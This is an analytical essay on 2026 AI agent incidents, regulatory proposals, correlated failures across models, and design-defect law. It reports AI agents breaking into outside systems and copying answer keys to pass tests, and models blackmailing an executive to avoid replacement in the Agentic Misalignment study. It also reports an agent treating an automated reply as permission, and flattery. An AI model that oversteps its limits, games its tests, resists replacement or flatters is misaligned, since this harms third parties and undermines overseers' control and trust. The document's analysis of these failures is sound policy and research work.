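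Supporters of self-regulation also worry that binding rules would fix today's methods in place. If a law had required staff to read 1% of the messages that agents send each other, OpenAI's staff would have read about 700 of the more than 70,000 messages and files its agents exchanged in July, and might have missed the plan. An AI monitor, which might itself be outdated in a year, could have scanned all of them, but a company that had met the legal requirement might not have built one.

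This is a good objection to rules that prescribe methods, but a much weaker one to rules that prescribe results, such as a duty to tell a victim promptly about a break-in. The Kill Switch Act, for example, lets companies work out how to shut a system down.

The administration's main reason is competition with China. President Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. David Sacks called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America", in a post quoted by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The White House's March legislative framework proposed no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

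Competition is a stronger argument against a long pause than against a short one. The June export controls lasted less than three weeks. Agents that attack other American companies would also do little to help American developers in a race with China.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI, with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The one-page document commits each company to four layers of control:

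- internal controls on its models during training and use, including controls to stop them from hacking
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the process

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, and that the accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

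The first layer describes the failure that led to the July attack, but OpenAI's researchers already knew that the company's monitoring had gaps. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team is useful only if managers have to listen to it. A board committee might force them to, but directors also have to think about fundraising, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30bn at the time.

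IANS's account of the accord mentions no deadline for reporting incidents and no penalty for not reporting them. The auditors report to the board committee, so a company could comply with all four layers without telling the public anything.

The companies' record of disclosure is mixed. OpenAI announced its role in the July attack the day after concluding that it was involved, but Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in. Anthropic was slower. Anadolu Agency's "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (July 2026) reports that the company disclosed the breaches on 30 July, although the tests dated back to April. That delay is worrying whether Anthropic knew earlier or had failed to notice. The public learned only in November, from California's complaint, that OpenAI had had more than 80 losses of control.

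Federal oversight is also partly secret. An executive order of 2 June lets the government examine advanced models for up to a month before release if developers volunteer, according to Newsday (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that the government had not published the framework for these reviews. Without it, outsiders can hardly check whether companies are following the rules. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked Trump to release the framework.

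The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which implies that self-regulation may not be enough. Its external auditors would also need a common standard. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". If they are, they have a weak argument against paying for the harm they cause.

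### After the midterms

Democrats will take control of both chambers in January. Lau and colleagues report that the party will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override him.

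Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. His chances of passing it should improve in the new Congress because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, and Moran now co-chairs a new cross-party caucus on AI safety.

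Talks on the Senate draft were at a standstill by 29 September, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). By late November, he hoped for agreement in the next Congress instead (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

A narrow power that needs a judge's approval, like the one Anthropic proposed, may have the best chance of becoming law, because a leading developer already supports it and it limits what officials can do. State law remains an obstacle because both Anthropic's bill and the Senate draft would override some state rules, and Lieu has said he would reject a federal standard that stops states from being stricter.

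## Whether the models share one failure, and why

OpenAI answered California's lawsuit by saying that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem. A judge would want to know whether that is true, and so would an official deciding whether to halt one model or all of them. Researchers can check by giving models from several developers the same test. They usually find that every model fails sometimes, but some fail many times as often as others.

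### Several developers, one test

The Anthropic study *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each model handled the email of an invented company. In the best-known scenario, it read that an executive with a damaging secret was about to replace it. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times per model and counted the runs in which the model threatened to reveal the secret.

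Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so in 12%, and two other OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, in 9% and 1%. These last three were tested on a modified scenario, in OpenAI's case because the models had often misread the original, so their rates are not strictly comparable with the others. But the modification probably can't explain the whole gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 80% and its o4-mini at 1%.

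The researchers had deliberately left the models few acceptable ways to reach their goals, and they knew of no such conduct in ordinary use. The rates would therefore greatly overstate the danger in a normal office. The rates also depended on the developer's or deployer's instructions. In one comparison, an instruction forbidding such conduct cut the rate from 96% to 37%.

Flattery is just as widespread. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. They used 3,027 requests for everyday advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had decided the writer was in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful actions, such as faking a supervisor's signature. They counted how often each model explicitly approved of what the user had done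 or planned to do.

On average the models approved 49% more often than people did. They sided with the writer in 51% of the forum cases, and they approved of 47% of the harmful actions on which they took a clear side. Rates varied widely between models. The Jerusalem Post reports 94% for one of Meta's models. If that figure refers to the forum cases, the other ten averaged about 47%.

The comparison with people may be a little unfair to the models, because the human answers came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, who are probably blunter than a friend would be. The models also often avoided taking sides, so the typical model's rate on harmful actions is based on only about 1,430 of the 6,560 statements, and that set differed from model to model. The general finding is reliable enough, but small differences between two models in this study mean little.

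The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked for rule-breaking in its hacking tests, in which a model must find a hidden string of letters and numbers within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counted a model as cheating if it left the scope of the task or broke a stated rule to get the answer. Every model tested tried this at least some of the time. The rate did not rise or fall consistently with the model's ability, and the methods varied widely. AISI concluded that the way a developer trains a model substantially affects cheating. An automated monitor did most of the counting and may have missed cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

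AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs from its own tests in July, in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge with internet access and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

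There are too few runs to support a clear ranking of the models. The five models with clean records had only about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved in one run out of ten would still get through nine runs cleanly about 39% of the time. The nine runs of Mythos 5 were also not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them, so a single agent's choice may have led to several of the bad runs.

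AISI followed this up in September with a simulation that could not reach real systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often three OpenAI models completed an attack on software outside the scope of the task: Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally completed an attack when AISI rewrote the instructions to spell out the limits.

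Astra also often asked for permission, which the other two never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A tester who counted only completed attacks would miss this difference, which may matter a good deal to a company that has someone available to refuse permission.

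OpenAI's tests rank the same two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions or get round controls when it browses the web or does office work. OpenAI has an interest in its new model looking better than its old one, but both sets of results could be right. Straying from an assigned target may be a different failure from attacking a third party to reach that target, and a developer could reduce one while the other became more common.

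"Acting outside authorised limits" is therefore probably too broad a label for a common test or a legal claim. The definition needs to specify the kind of limit the model crossed and what it was trying to do at the time.

### Wrong in the same way

Two models can fail equally often without making the same mistakes. To see whether the mistakes match, researchers compare the wrong answers that different models give to the same question.

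Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. Their best-known result is that when two models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This figure comes from 71 models answering 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, so two models choosing wrong answers at random would have agreed 33% of the time. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

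Sharing a developer made little difference. Two models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often in the larger collection and 2 points more often in the smaller one. Accuracy mattered more in the smaller collection, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 14 points more often than two average models. Kim and colleagues suggest that the better models may be converging, whoever makes them.

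Errors in the answer key could produce part of this pattern. Suppose the key is wrong on 30 questions out of 1,000, and two strong models answer all 30 correctly but are marked wrong. Both models also get 50 other questions wrong, and on about 17 of these they pick the same wrong option by chance. They would then appear to agree on 47 of 80 shared errors, or 59%, even though their real mistakes match only by chance. Weaker models would know fewer of the 30 true answers and so would agree less often, which is also what Kim and colleagues found. Anyone using such figures as evidence should check the answer key first.

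*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a newer test in a narrower field, found even closer agreement. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%. A deployer may therefore fail to catch one model's errors by asking several others.

At least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the knowledge to avoid almost every mistake already exists somewhere in the industry. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing independently at random would be right about 98.7% of the time. The models were plainly not guessing at random, but when only one model was right, it may still have been lucky.

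*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found only 160 that every model got wrong. On some of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, while on others their choices were scattered almost as widely as random guesses.

These universal failures matter most to the people they affect, who cannot avoid them by switching products. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied commercial systems for recognising speech, facial expressions and the mood of a text. They compared three companies' systems on each of 11 datasets between 2020 and 2022, before chatbots became popular. In one speech dataset, the three systems failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings. All three failed together on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with about 2.7% if their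 failures had been independent.

Every system may fail on some recordings because those recordings are harder than others. Toups and colleagues, however, had no difficulty labelling the examples of universal failure they looked at in the facial expression data. They point out that difficulty depends on who is doing the task. The researchers also compared dermatology models with board-certified dermatologists, and found that the dermatologists' successes and failures overlapped even more than the models' did.

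Competition did little to help the people whom all three systems failed. When one company's system improved, only about 10% of the improvement came on cases that both rivals had got wrong, although these made up 27% of the cases it could have improved on. In one example, Amazon's system corrected 303 of its earlier mistakes, none of them cases that both rivals also got wrong.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring in which up to 20 employers used randomly chosen language models to rank the same applicants for the same job, and each employer interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so error can't explain the whole gap. But if one model wrongly rejects a good applicant, others are likely to do the same.

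### Suspected common causes

Developers train on much the same public text, so a mistake that many web pages repeat will probably turn up in many models. This plausibly explains why models give the same wrong answers about facts. It is a less convincing explanation for agents that break into servers, because an agent has to choose that course of action over many steps, and because models from one company differ so much in how often they do it, even though they presumably share much of their training data. Outsiders can hardly measure how much the training data of different developers overlaps, since the leading developers keep most of it secret.

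Training on human approval is a better explanation for flattery. After a model has learned from text, its developer usually shows people pairs of replies and asks which is better. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. If people prefer the flattering reply in 55 of 100 pairs, flattering replies will score slightly higher, and thousands of rounds of training can turn that small difference into a habit.

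A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues gives evidence for the first step. In its experiments, people talked to or read replies from a flattering or a non-flattering version of a chatbot. They rated the flattering replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use that chatbot again. Both groups described the AI as objective or fair about equally often (7% for the flattering version and 8% for the other), which suggests that people did not notice the flattery and so could hardly mark the chatbot down for it.

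OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update fits this explanation too. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. But each developer decides how much weight to give users' ratings, so even if all developers face the same temptation, their models need not be equally flattering.

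Some developers may also share a flawed scoring method. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them OpenAI researchers, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models invent facts partly because the usual tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of an answer would earn 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know". Developers that want to rank well will therefore end up with models that guess.

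They propose a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, the penalty should be three points. A model that is 20% sure would then lose 2.2 points on average by guessing, and one that is exactly 75% sure would neither gain nor lose on average. In general, for a threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t).

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces the errors to the first stage of training. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, then by the paper's estimate a model fresh from that stage would get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. All developers would share that part of the failure, but a model can avoid the error by declining to answer, and developers differ in how often their models do so. OpenAI reported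 that on one factual test o4-mini gave right answers 24% of the time and wrong ones 75% of the time. A smaller version of GPT-5 was right 22% of the time but wrong only 26%, because it declined to answer about half of the questions.

The same argument may apply to agents. A hacking test that awards a point for finding the hidden string and deducts nothing for breaking the rules gives a model a reason to break them. The AISI researchers who investigated the July incident think that nearly impossible tasks push models towards solutions that are more inventive and more likely to break the rules. Errors in the set-up had made some agents believe that the task had no legitimate solution. But AISI says this does not fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs an agent had everything it needed and still acted the same way.

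Finally, some models learn from others. A developer can train a new model on the answers of a stronger one. This is cheap and works well, but the new model may pick up the older one's faults along with its knowledge. Chatbot text now also reaches new models through the public web, even if no developer intends it.

Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A shared origin or one model learning from the other would explain the match, but the answers alone cannot prove either. Most pairs agree far less often, so direct copying probably isn't the main reason for the general agreement among models.

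Faults could also spread when one model grades another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. Training a model on such a judge's scores would reward it for sharing the judge's errors.

Each of these causes would leave different traces, so researchers could in principle tell them apart. The table lists the traces they should find if a given cause is responsible.

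| Suspected cause | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Similar training text | The failure is already present in the raw model, and correcting the relevant text reduces it |
| Training on human approval | The failure is weak in the raw model and grows as the developer gives people's ratings more weight |
| Tests that reward guessing or rule-breaking | The failure shrinks when the scoring penalises it and the rest of the training stays the same |
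| Training on other models' outputs | Models share harmless quirks as well as faults, and the closest matches are between a model and those it learned from |
| Faulty questions or test environments | The failure largely disappears when somebody repairs the test and repeats it |

Several causes may operate at once, so one result will rarely be enough to identify them. Suppose a raw model endorses 20% of harmful plans, and 45% after training on approval. Similar training text might account for the first 20 points and the approval training for the other 25. If a rival's model went from 20% to 22%, the two companies would share the first cause but not the second. A test of the finished products alone would find 45% and 22%, which is not enough to tell which causes they share.

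Most of these comparisons require intermediate versions of the models, which the leading developers seldom release. Researchers can start with models whose developers publish both the raw and finished versions, but the results may not carry over to the most capable models.

### The breaches of summer 2026

In less than three weeks in July and August, models from four developers became involved in unauthorised or out-of-scope activity during hacking tests. These incidents appear to strongly support OpenAI's claim that the problem is industry-wide, but *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, an article in the legal technology publication ComplexDiscovery, argues against treating them as one escape repeated four times. The table compares the incidents, along with AISI's own runs.

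| Developer of the model | Who ran the test | How the model got outside the intended limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face breach) | OpenAI | It found an unknown vulnerability in a closed environment |
| Anthropic | Irregular, an outside testing company | A set-up error had left the internet connected |
| Meta | Irregular | A set-up error had left the internet connected |
| Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer | Frontier Security, another outside testing company | A list of permitted websites included one that held the answers |
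| Anthropic and OpenAI (AISI runs) | AISI | AISI had connected the internet deliberately |

The Anthropic and Meta cases are the most similar, possibly because Irregular ran both tests. An Irregular spokesperson said that the Meta incident arose from the same fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Irregular also operated the environment in a separate incident involving OpenAI's models, though not in the Hugging Face breach. A faulty test environment can make different companies' models fail in similar ways, so similar failures in Irregular's tests don't show that the models share a flaw.

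Anthropic blamed the test set-up and the way it was run, and said the incidents were not a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developer intends. The company has an interest in that explanation, which is probably incomplete because the models did not all respond to the faulty set-up in the same way. The instructions wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, but some kept treating the exercise as a simulation even when the evidence suggested that they had reached real systems. The newest model that Anthropic reviewed recognised that it was on a real system and stopped.

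Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that had reached outside systems, or about one in 23,500. That rate is reassuring only if many of the runs had a live connection and a task that gave the model some reason to use it. If only 60 did, the rate among them was one in ten. Meta has not published a full incident report, so its models cannot yet be compared with Anthropic's.

The incidents group differently when sorted by what the models were trying to do. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to learn about the test they were taking, and retrieved answers to it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 copied the answer key from a public website. OpenAI's incident was far more serious, but both look like attempts to pass a test by unintended means, which AISI also found in every model it checked. By this measure, OpenAI's case is closer to Moonshot's than to Anthropic's, even though Moonshot's model never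 broke out of anything.

AISI's runs differ again. The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but OpenAI says nobody had explicitly told them how they could and could not use the open internet. AISI accepts that this may have contributed to their behaviour. A human contractor given the same instructions would still know not to deceive strangers, so the omission only partly explains the behaviour.

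Set-up errors will probably keep complicating these comparisons. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that in a later test AISI accidentally gave two OpenAI models more access to a simulated network than intended, though this time the models had no internet access.

A better comparison would put every developer's newest model in the same sealed environment, with the same instructions and a fake exit. Testers would run each model hundreds of times, both with the exit closed and with it open, and remove anything left behind by earlier agents. If all the models used the open exit at similar rates, OpenAI would have good evidence for its claim. If one developer's models used it in 1% of runs and another's in 30%, the industry would still have a recurring failure, but the similarity would come more from the opportunity than from the models.

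### A checklist for calling two failures the same

The first four questions test whether two developers' models have the same failure. The last three test whether the failure has the same cause in both, which takes much stronger evidence to show.

1. Would one written definition, applied by a person who did not know which company made the model, count both cases as failures?
2. Did both models have the same task, instructions, access and safeguards? If the same outside company ran both tests, has another tester repeated the result?
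3. Were the models trying to achieve the same thing? An agent that wants the answer to a test may need a different remedy from one that mistakes a real company for part of the exercise.
4. Did each model have enough independent runs to give a meaningful rate, and how far apart are the rates?
5. Do the models fail on the same questions or in the same situations, and do they give the same wrong response, after somebody has checked that the test itself is sound?
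6. Does a change that reduces the failure in one model, such as a different scoring rule or less weight on users' ratings, also reduce it in the other?
7. Did the failure appear at the same stage of training in both models, and did either model learn from the other or from a common ancestor?

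## Whether a shared failure is a design defect or a property of the technology

When several companies' models share a failure with the same cause, that cause may be a bad choice that every developer made or something that no developer can yet avoid. Flattery that comes from training on users' ratings looks like the result of a choice, because a developer can give the ratings less weight. Occasionally inventing a fact may be unavoidable in any system that composes new sentences. In court, a company that could have designed out a danger may have to pay damages, while several old doctrines protect a company that could not.

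### How courts decide that a design is defective

American product liability is mostly state law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes summaries of it called Restatements, which courts often follow. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Jurors can apply this consumer expectations test from their own experience. For example, people who buy a kettle know that boiling water scalds, but they don't expect the handle to come off.

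Under the consumer expectations test, developers are more likely to be liable for shocking failures, since no parent expects a homework helper to discuss methods of suicide with a child. The test works less well for familiar failures. Most users now know that chatbots invent facts, so a developer can argue that an invented fact is no worse than users expected. On that reasoning, an industry could stop being liable for a failure it left uncorrected long enough for users to expect it.

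Advertising can raise expectations again. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, promoting GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and alleges that OpenAI's advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. A company that advertises its chatbot as an expert can hardly argue that everyone expected it to make mistakes.

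The consumer expectations test also fits poorly when the people harmed never bought the product. Hugging Face had not bought the agents that attacked it, and it is hard to say what an ordinary consumer expects of another company's testing. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because of product liability law's special focus on consumers.

The main alternative is to weigh risk against benefit. Under section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Jurors consider what the alternative would have cost and whether it would have made the product less useful or created new dangers.

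The victim does not have to build the alternative design. An expert could testify that giving users' ratings half as much weight in training would have cut the flattery without making the chatbot less helpful. But retraining a leading model to prove this would cost more than most claims are worth, so the expert would have to rely largely on the developer's own earlier experiments, obtained by court order.

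California and Florida, where the most prominent AI cases are under way, depart from section 2(b). In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a victim can win on either the consumer expectations test or the risk-benefit test. Under the second, once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The California Supreme Court later limited the consumer expectations test to products that jurors can judge from everyday experience, which may exclude some failures of AI models. Florida's Supreme Court chose consumer expectations in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), an asbestos case, and refused to make victims prove that a better design existed.

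The argument that nobody knows how to build a better chatbot is therefore a stronger defence in a state that follows section 2(b). In California the developer would have to persuade the jury that its chatbot's benefits outweighed its risks, and in Florida the victim could win without proposing an alternative design.

### Doctrines for dangers that nobody can remove

The Restatement (Second) of Torts makes an exception for unavoidably unsafe products. Its example is the rabies vaccine, which sometimes had severe side effects but protected people from a disease that nearly always killed them. A company that prepares such a product properly and warns of its dangers is not strictly liable for the harm the product does. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), a case about the drug DES, California's Supreme Court extended similar protection to all prescription drugs. Victims can still sue over poor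 warnings or negligence.

Courts have mostly limited the exception for unavoidably unsafe products to medical ones, and a chatbot developer would struggle to qualify. The exception covers a vaccine whose danger can't be separated from its protection, but a chatbot can help with homework or tax forms without flattering anyone. The argument is more plausible for invented facts, since a model that can write new sentences can also write false ones. The developer would still have to show that it had warned users clearly.

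Manufacturers also argue that their product matched the state of the art. Lawyers use the phrase for three different things: what most companies in the industry do, the safest technology on sale, and the most advanced knowledge anywhere. A developer whose agents were no worse than average would meet only the first, which is the easiest. The Restatement (Third) treats rivals' designs as relevant evidence, but it lets a jury find a defect even if no manufacturer had used a better design, provided that an expert shows such a design was practicable.

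Courts are also reluctant to condemn a whole category of product. Alcohol and guns hurt many people, but most judges think a legislature should decide whether anyone may sell them. New Jersey's Supreme Court took a different view in *O'Brien v. Muskin* (1983), in which a man was injured diving into an above-ground pool. The court held that a jury could find the pool too dangerous to sell even if no better design was possible. The state's legislature largely reversed this four years later. The Restatement (Third) leaves room for liability without an alternative design when a product is very dangerous and nearly useless, such as an exploding cigar.

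The nonprofits that want a Californian court to bar further development of the most advanced models are in effect challenging a whole category of product. They are suing under unfair competition law, so the product cases do not bind the judge, but the judge may be just as reluctant to rule against a whole category. Narrower claims avoid this difficulty. For example, a judge who will not ban chatbots might still rule against one that speaks to children as a romantic partner, because the same chatbot without the romance is an obvious alternative.

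### Five models and one test

Suppose testers hold 1,000 conversations with each of five chatbots, posing as patients who want to stop a prescribed medicine. A chatbot fails if it wrongly agrees. The five fail in 2%, 3%, 4%, 18% and 20% of conversations. The testers also record how often each chatbot needlessly refuses to discuss the medicine. The table uses assumed figures of $400 for the average harm from a failure and $20 for the cost to the user of each needless refusal.

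| Model | Fails | Share of its failures above the best achieved rate | Refuses needlessly | Cost per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 2% | None | 30% | $14,000 |
| W | 3% | 33% | 5% | $13,000 |
| X | 4% | 50% | 4% | $16,800 |
| Y | 18% | 89% | 2% | $72,400 |
| Z | 20% | 90% | 2% | $80,400 |

Three rivals keep their failure rates to 4% or less, so a better design than Z's probably exists. A family harmed by Z could argue that nine out of ten such failures would not have happened at V's rate of 2%, the lowest achieved. A family harmed by X could argue this for only half of X's failures, which falls just short of showing that a better design would more likely than not have prevented the harm. A family harmed by V could not point to a safer rival, and the remaining 2% may be a property of the technology.

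But a rival's lower rate is only evidence of a better design. The family suing Z's developer would still have to show what V's developer did differently and that Z's developer could have done the same. If V's low rate came from a secret method or far more computing power, Z's developer could argue that the alternative was not practicable for it. It could also argue that V came out six months after Z. That timing argument is reasonable for a heater that left the factory long ago, but weaker for a chatbot that the developer runs on its own servers and can change at any time.

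The easiest alternative design to prove may be the developer's own earlier version. OpenAI reversed a flattering update to GPT-4o by restoring the previous version, so it had a less flattering design available. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) describes a similar claim in a suit by the parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose at 19. They allege that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drugs and began doing so after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024. If they can prove this, they won't need a rival's model for comparison. OpenAI says the version he used is no longer available.

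V is the safest model, but it refuses so many reasonable questions that W, which fails slightly more often, costs users less overall. On these figures, W's design is therefore not defective compared with V's. V would be the better design if the average failure did more than $500 of harm, and a jury would largely have to estimate that average. But Y and Z cost more than five times as much as W, and no plausible change to the price of a refusal would close that gap.

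Z's developer might say that its model is by far the best of the five at programming. But the law compares Z with a less flattering version of Z, so V's developer does not have to be good at everything. Z's programming ability would matter only if reducing the flattery made it worse.

Even the lowest failure rate achieved so far may be reducible. All five developers may have overlooked the same remedy, or found it too expensive while no rival was using it. One OpenAI model invented far fewer facts than an older one largely because it declined to answer more often, which developers could presumably have encouraged earlier. V's 2% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the part of the failure that is due to the technology.

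A developer can also improve the product without improving the model. If V's developer added a separate check that caught half of the bad replies about medicines, users would see a failure rate of 1%, although the model still failed 2% of the time. The check would also block some good replies, so jurors would have to weigh those against the bad replies it caught.

This matters even more for agents. An agent that tries to reach a forbidden server in 2% of its runs does no harm there if the network blocks every attempt. Its developer may be right that nobody knows how to train the tendency away, but blocking the attempts is still a reasonable alternative design. California makes roughly this argument about the Hugging Face attack.

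If the remaining danger cannot be reduced, the developer still has to warn people about it, and could also keep the product away from those most at risk, for example by checking users' ages.

### When science could not have found the defect

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A product is not defective merely because a better one is on sale, so a European family could not win by showing only that V fails less often than Z. The family could still use V's failure rate to show how much safety people can reasonably expect.

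Article 11 protects a manufacturer that proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers often call this the development risks defence. The test uses the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. The EU's Court of Justice made accessibility part of the test in 1997, in a case against the United Kingdom. An adviser to the court gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a discovery in Chinese in a local journal. European manufacturers might fairly say they could not have known of it.

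The defence applies only if nobody could have discovered the defect, so a producer cannot rely on it merely because nobody could have cured the defect. In the English case *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), more than 100 people had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors had known that some donated blood carried the infection, but for much of the period they had no test to identify which bags. The judge, applying the EU's earlier directive, rejected the defence because the danger was known, even though nobody could have found it in a particular bag.

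Chatbot developers are in a similar position. They know their models will flatter some users into bad decisions, but they can't predict which conversations will go wrong. If courts follow the reasoning in the blood case, developers can hardly ever use the defence for a widely reported failure. OpenAI's reply to California, that every major laboratory has identified the problem, would count against it here too.

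A developer's best defence would be to describe the failure narrowly. It might succeed if the defect behind the July attack is taken to be the agents' message board, which hardly anyone had predicted. The broader description, that the agents break rules, seems fairer, because a company that knows this can seal the test environment without predicting exactly what they will do.

How long the defence lasts also depends on how the developer supplies the model. Suppose a company releases a model in January with a failure that nobody could have discovered. Researchers publish the failure in March, and the model harms somebody in May. If the company runs the model on its own servers, the defence probably no longer applies, because the Directive also counts knowledge gained while the product is within the manufacturer's control. If customers downloaded the model in January and the company can no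 longer update it, the defence may survive. That would give developers one more legal reason to release models for download.

Member states may restrict the defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest. Those that had already excluded it may keep their rules. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it entirely under the earlier directive. A developer selling the same chatbot across Europe could therefore have the defence in one country but not in another.

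Developers may do better by arguing that a known and unavoidable failure is not a defect, since nobody is entitled to expect a perfect chatbot. English judges have disagreed about whether it matters that a danger was unavoidable. The judge in the blood case thought it irrelevant, while another, in a 2016 case about an artificial hip, thought it could be relevant. Neither ruling binds courts in the EU, which will have to settle the point under the new Directive.

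### What the courts have done so far

No American court appears to have given a final ruling on whether an AI model's failure was a design defect. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closest. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let Garcia's claims for defective design and failure to warn go forward.

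Lawyers disagree about what the judge decided. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), she determined that the chatbot was a product, which matters because strict product liability generally does not apply to services. But Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written for companies defending such cases, describes the question as still open. Both readings are defensible. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. However, she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, when a court assumes that the plaintiff's alleged facts are true, and the case settled before anyone tested them.

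The company had also argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's speech. The judge accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

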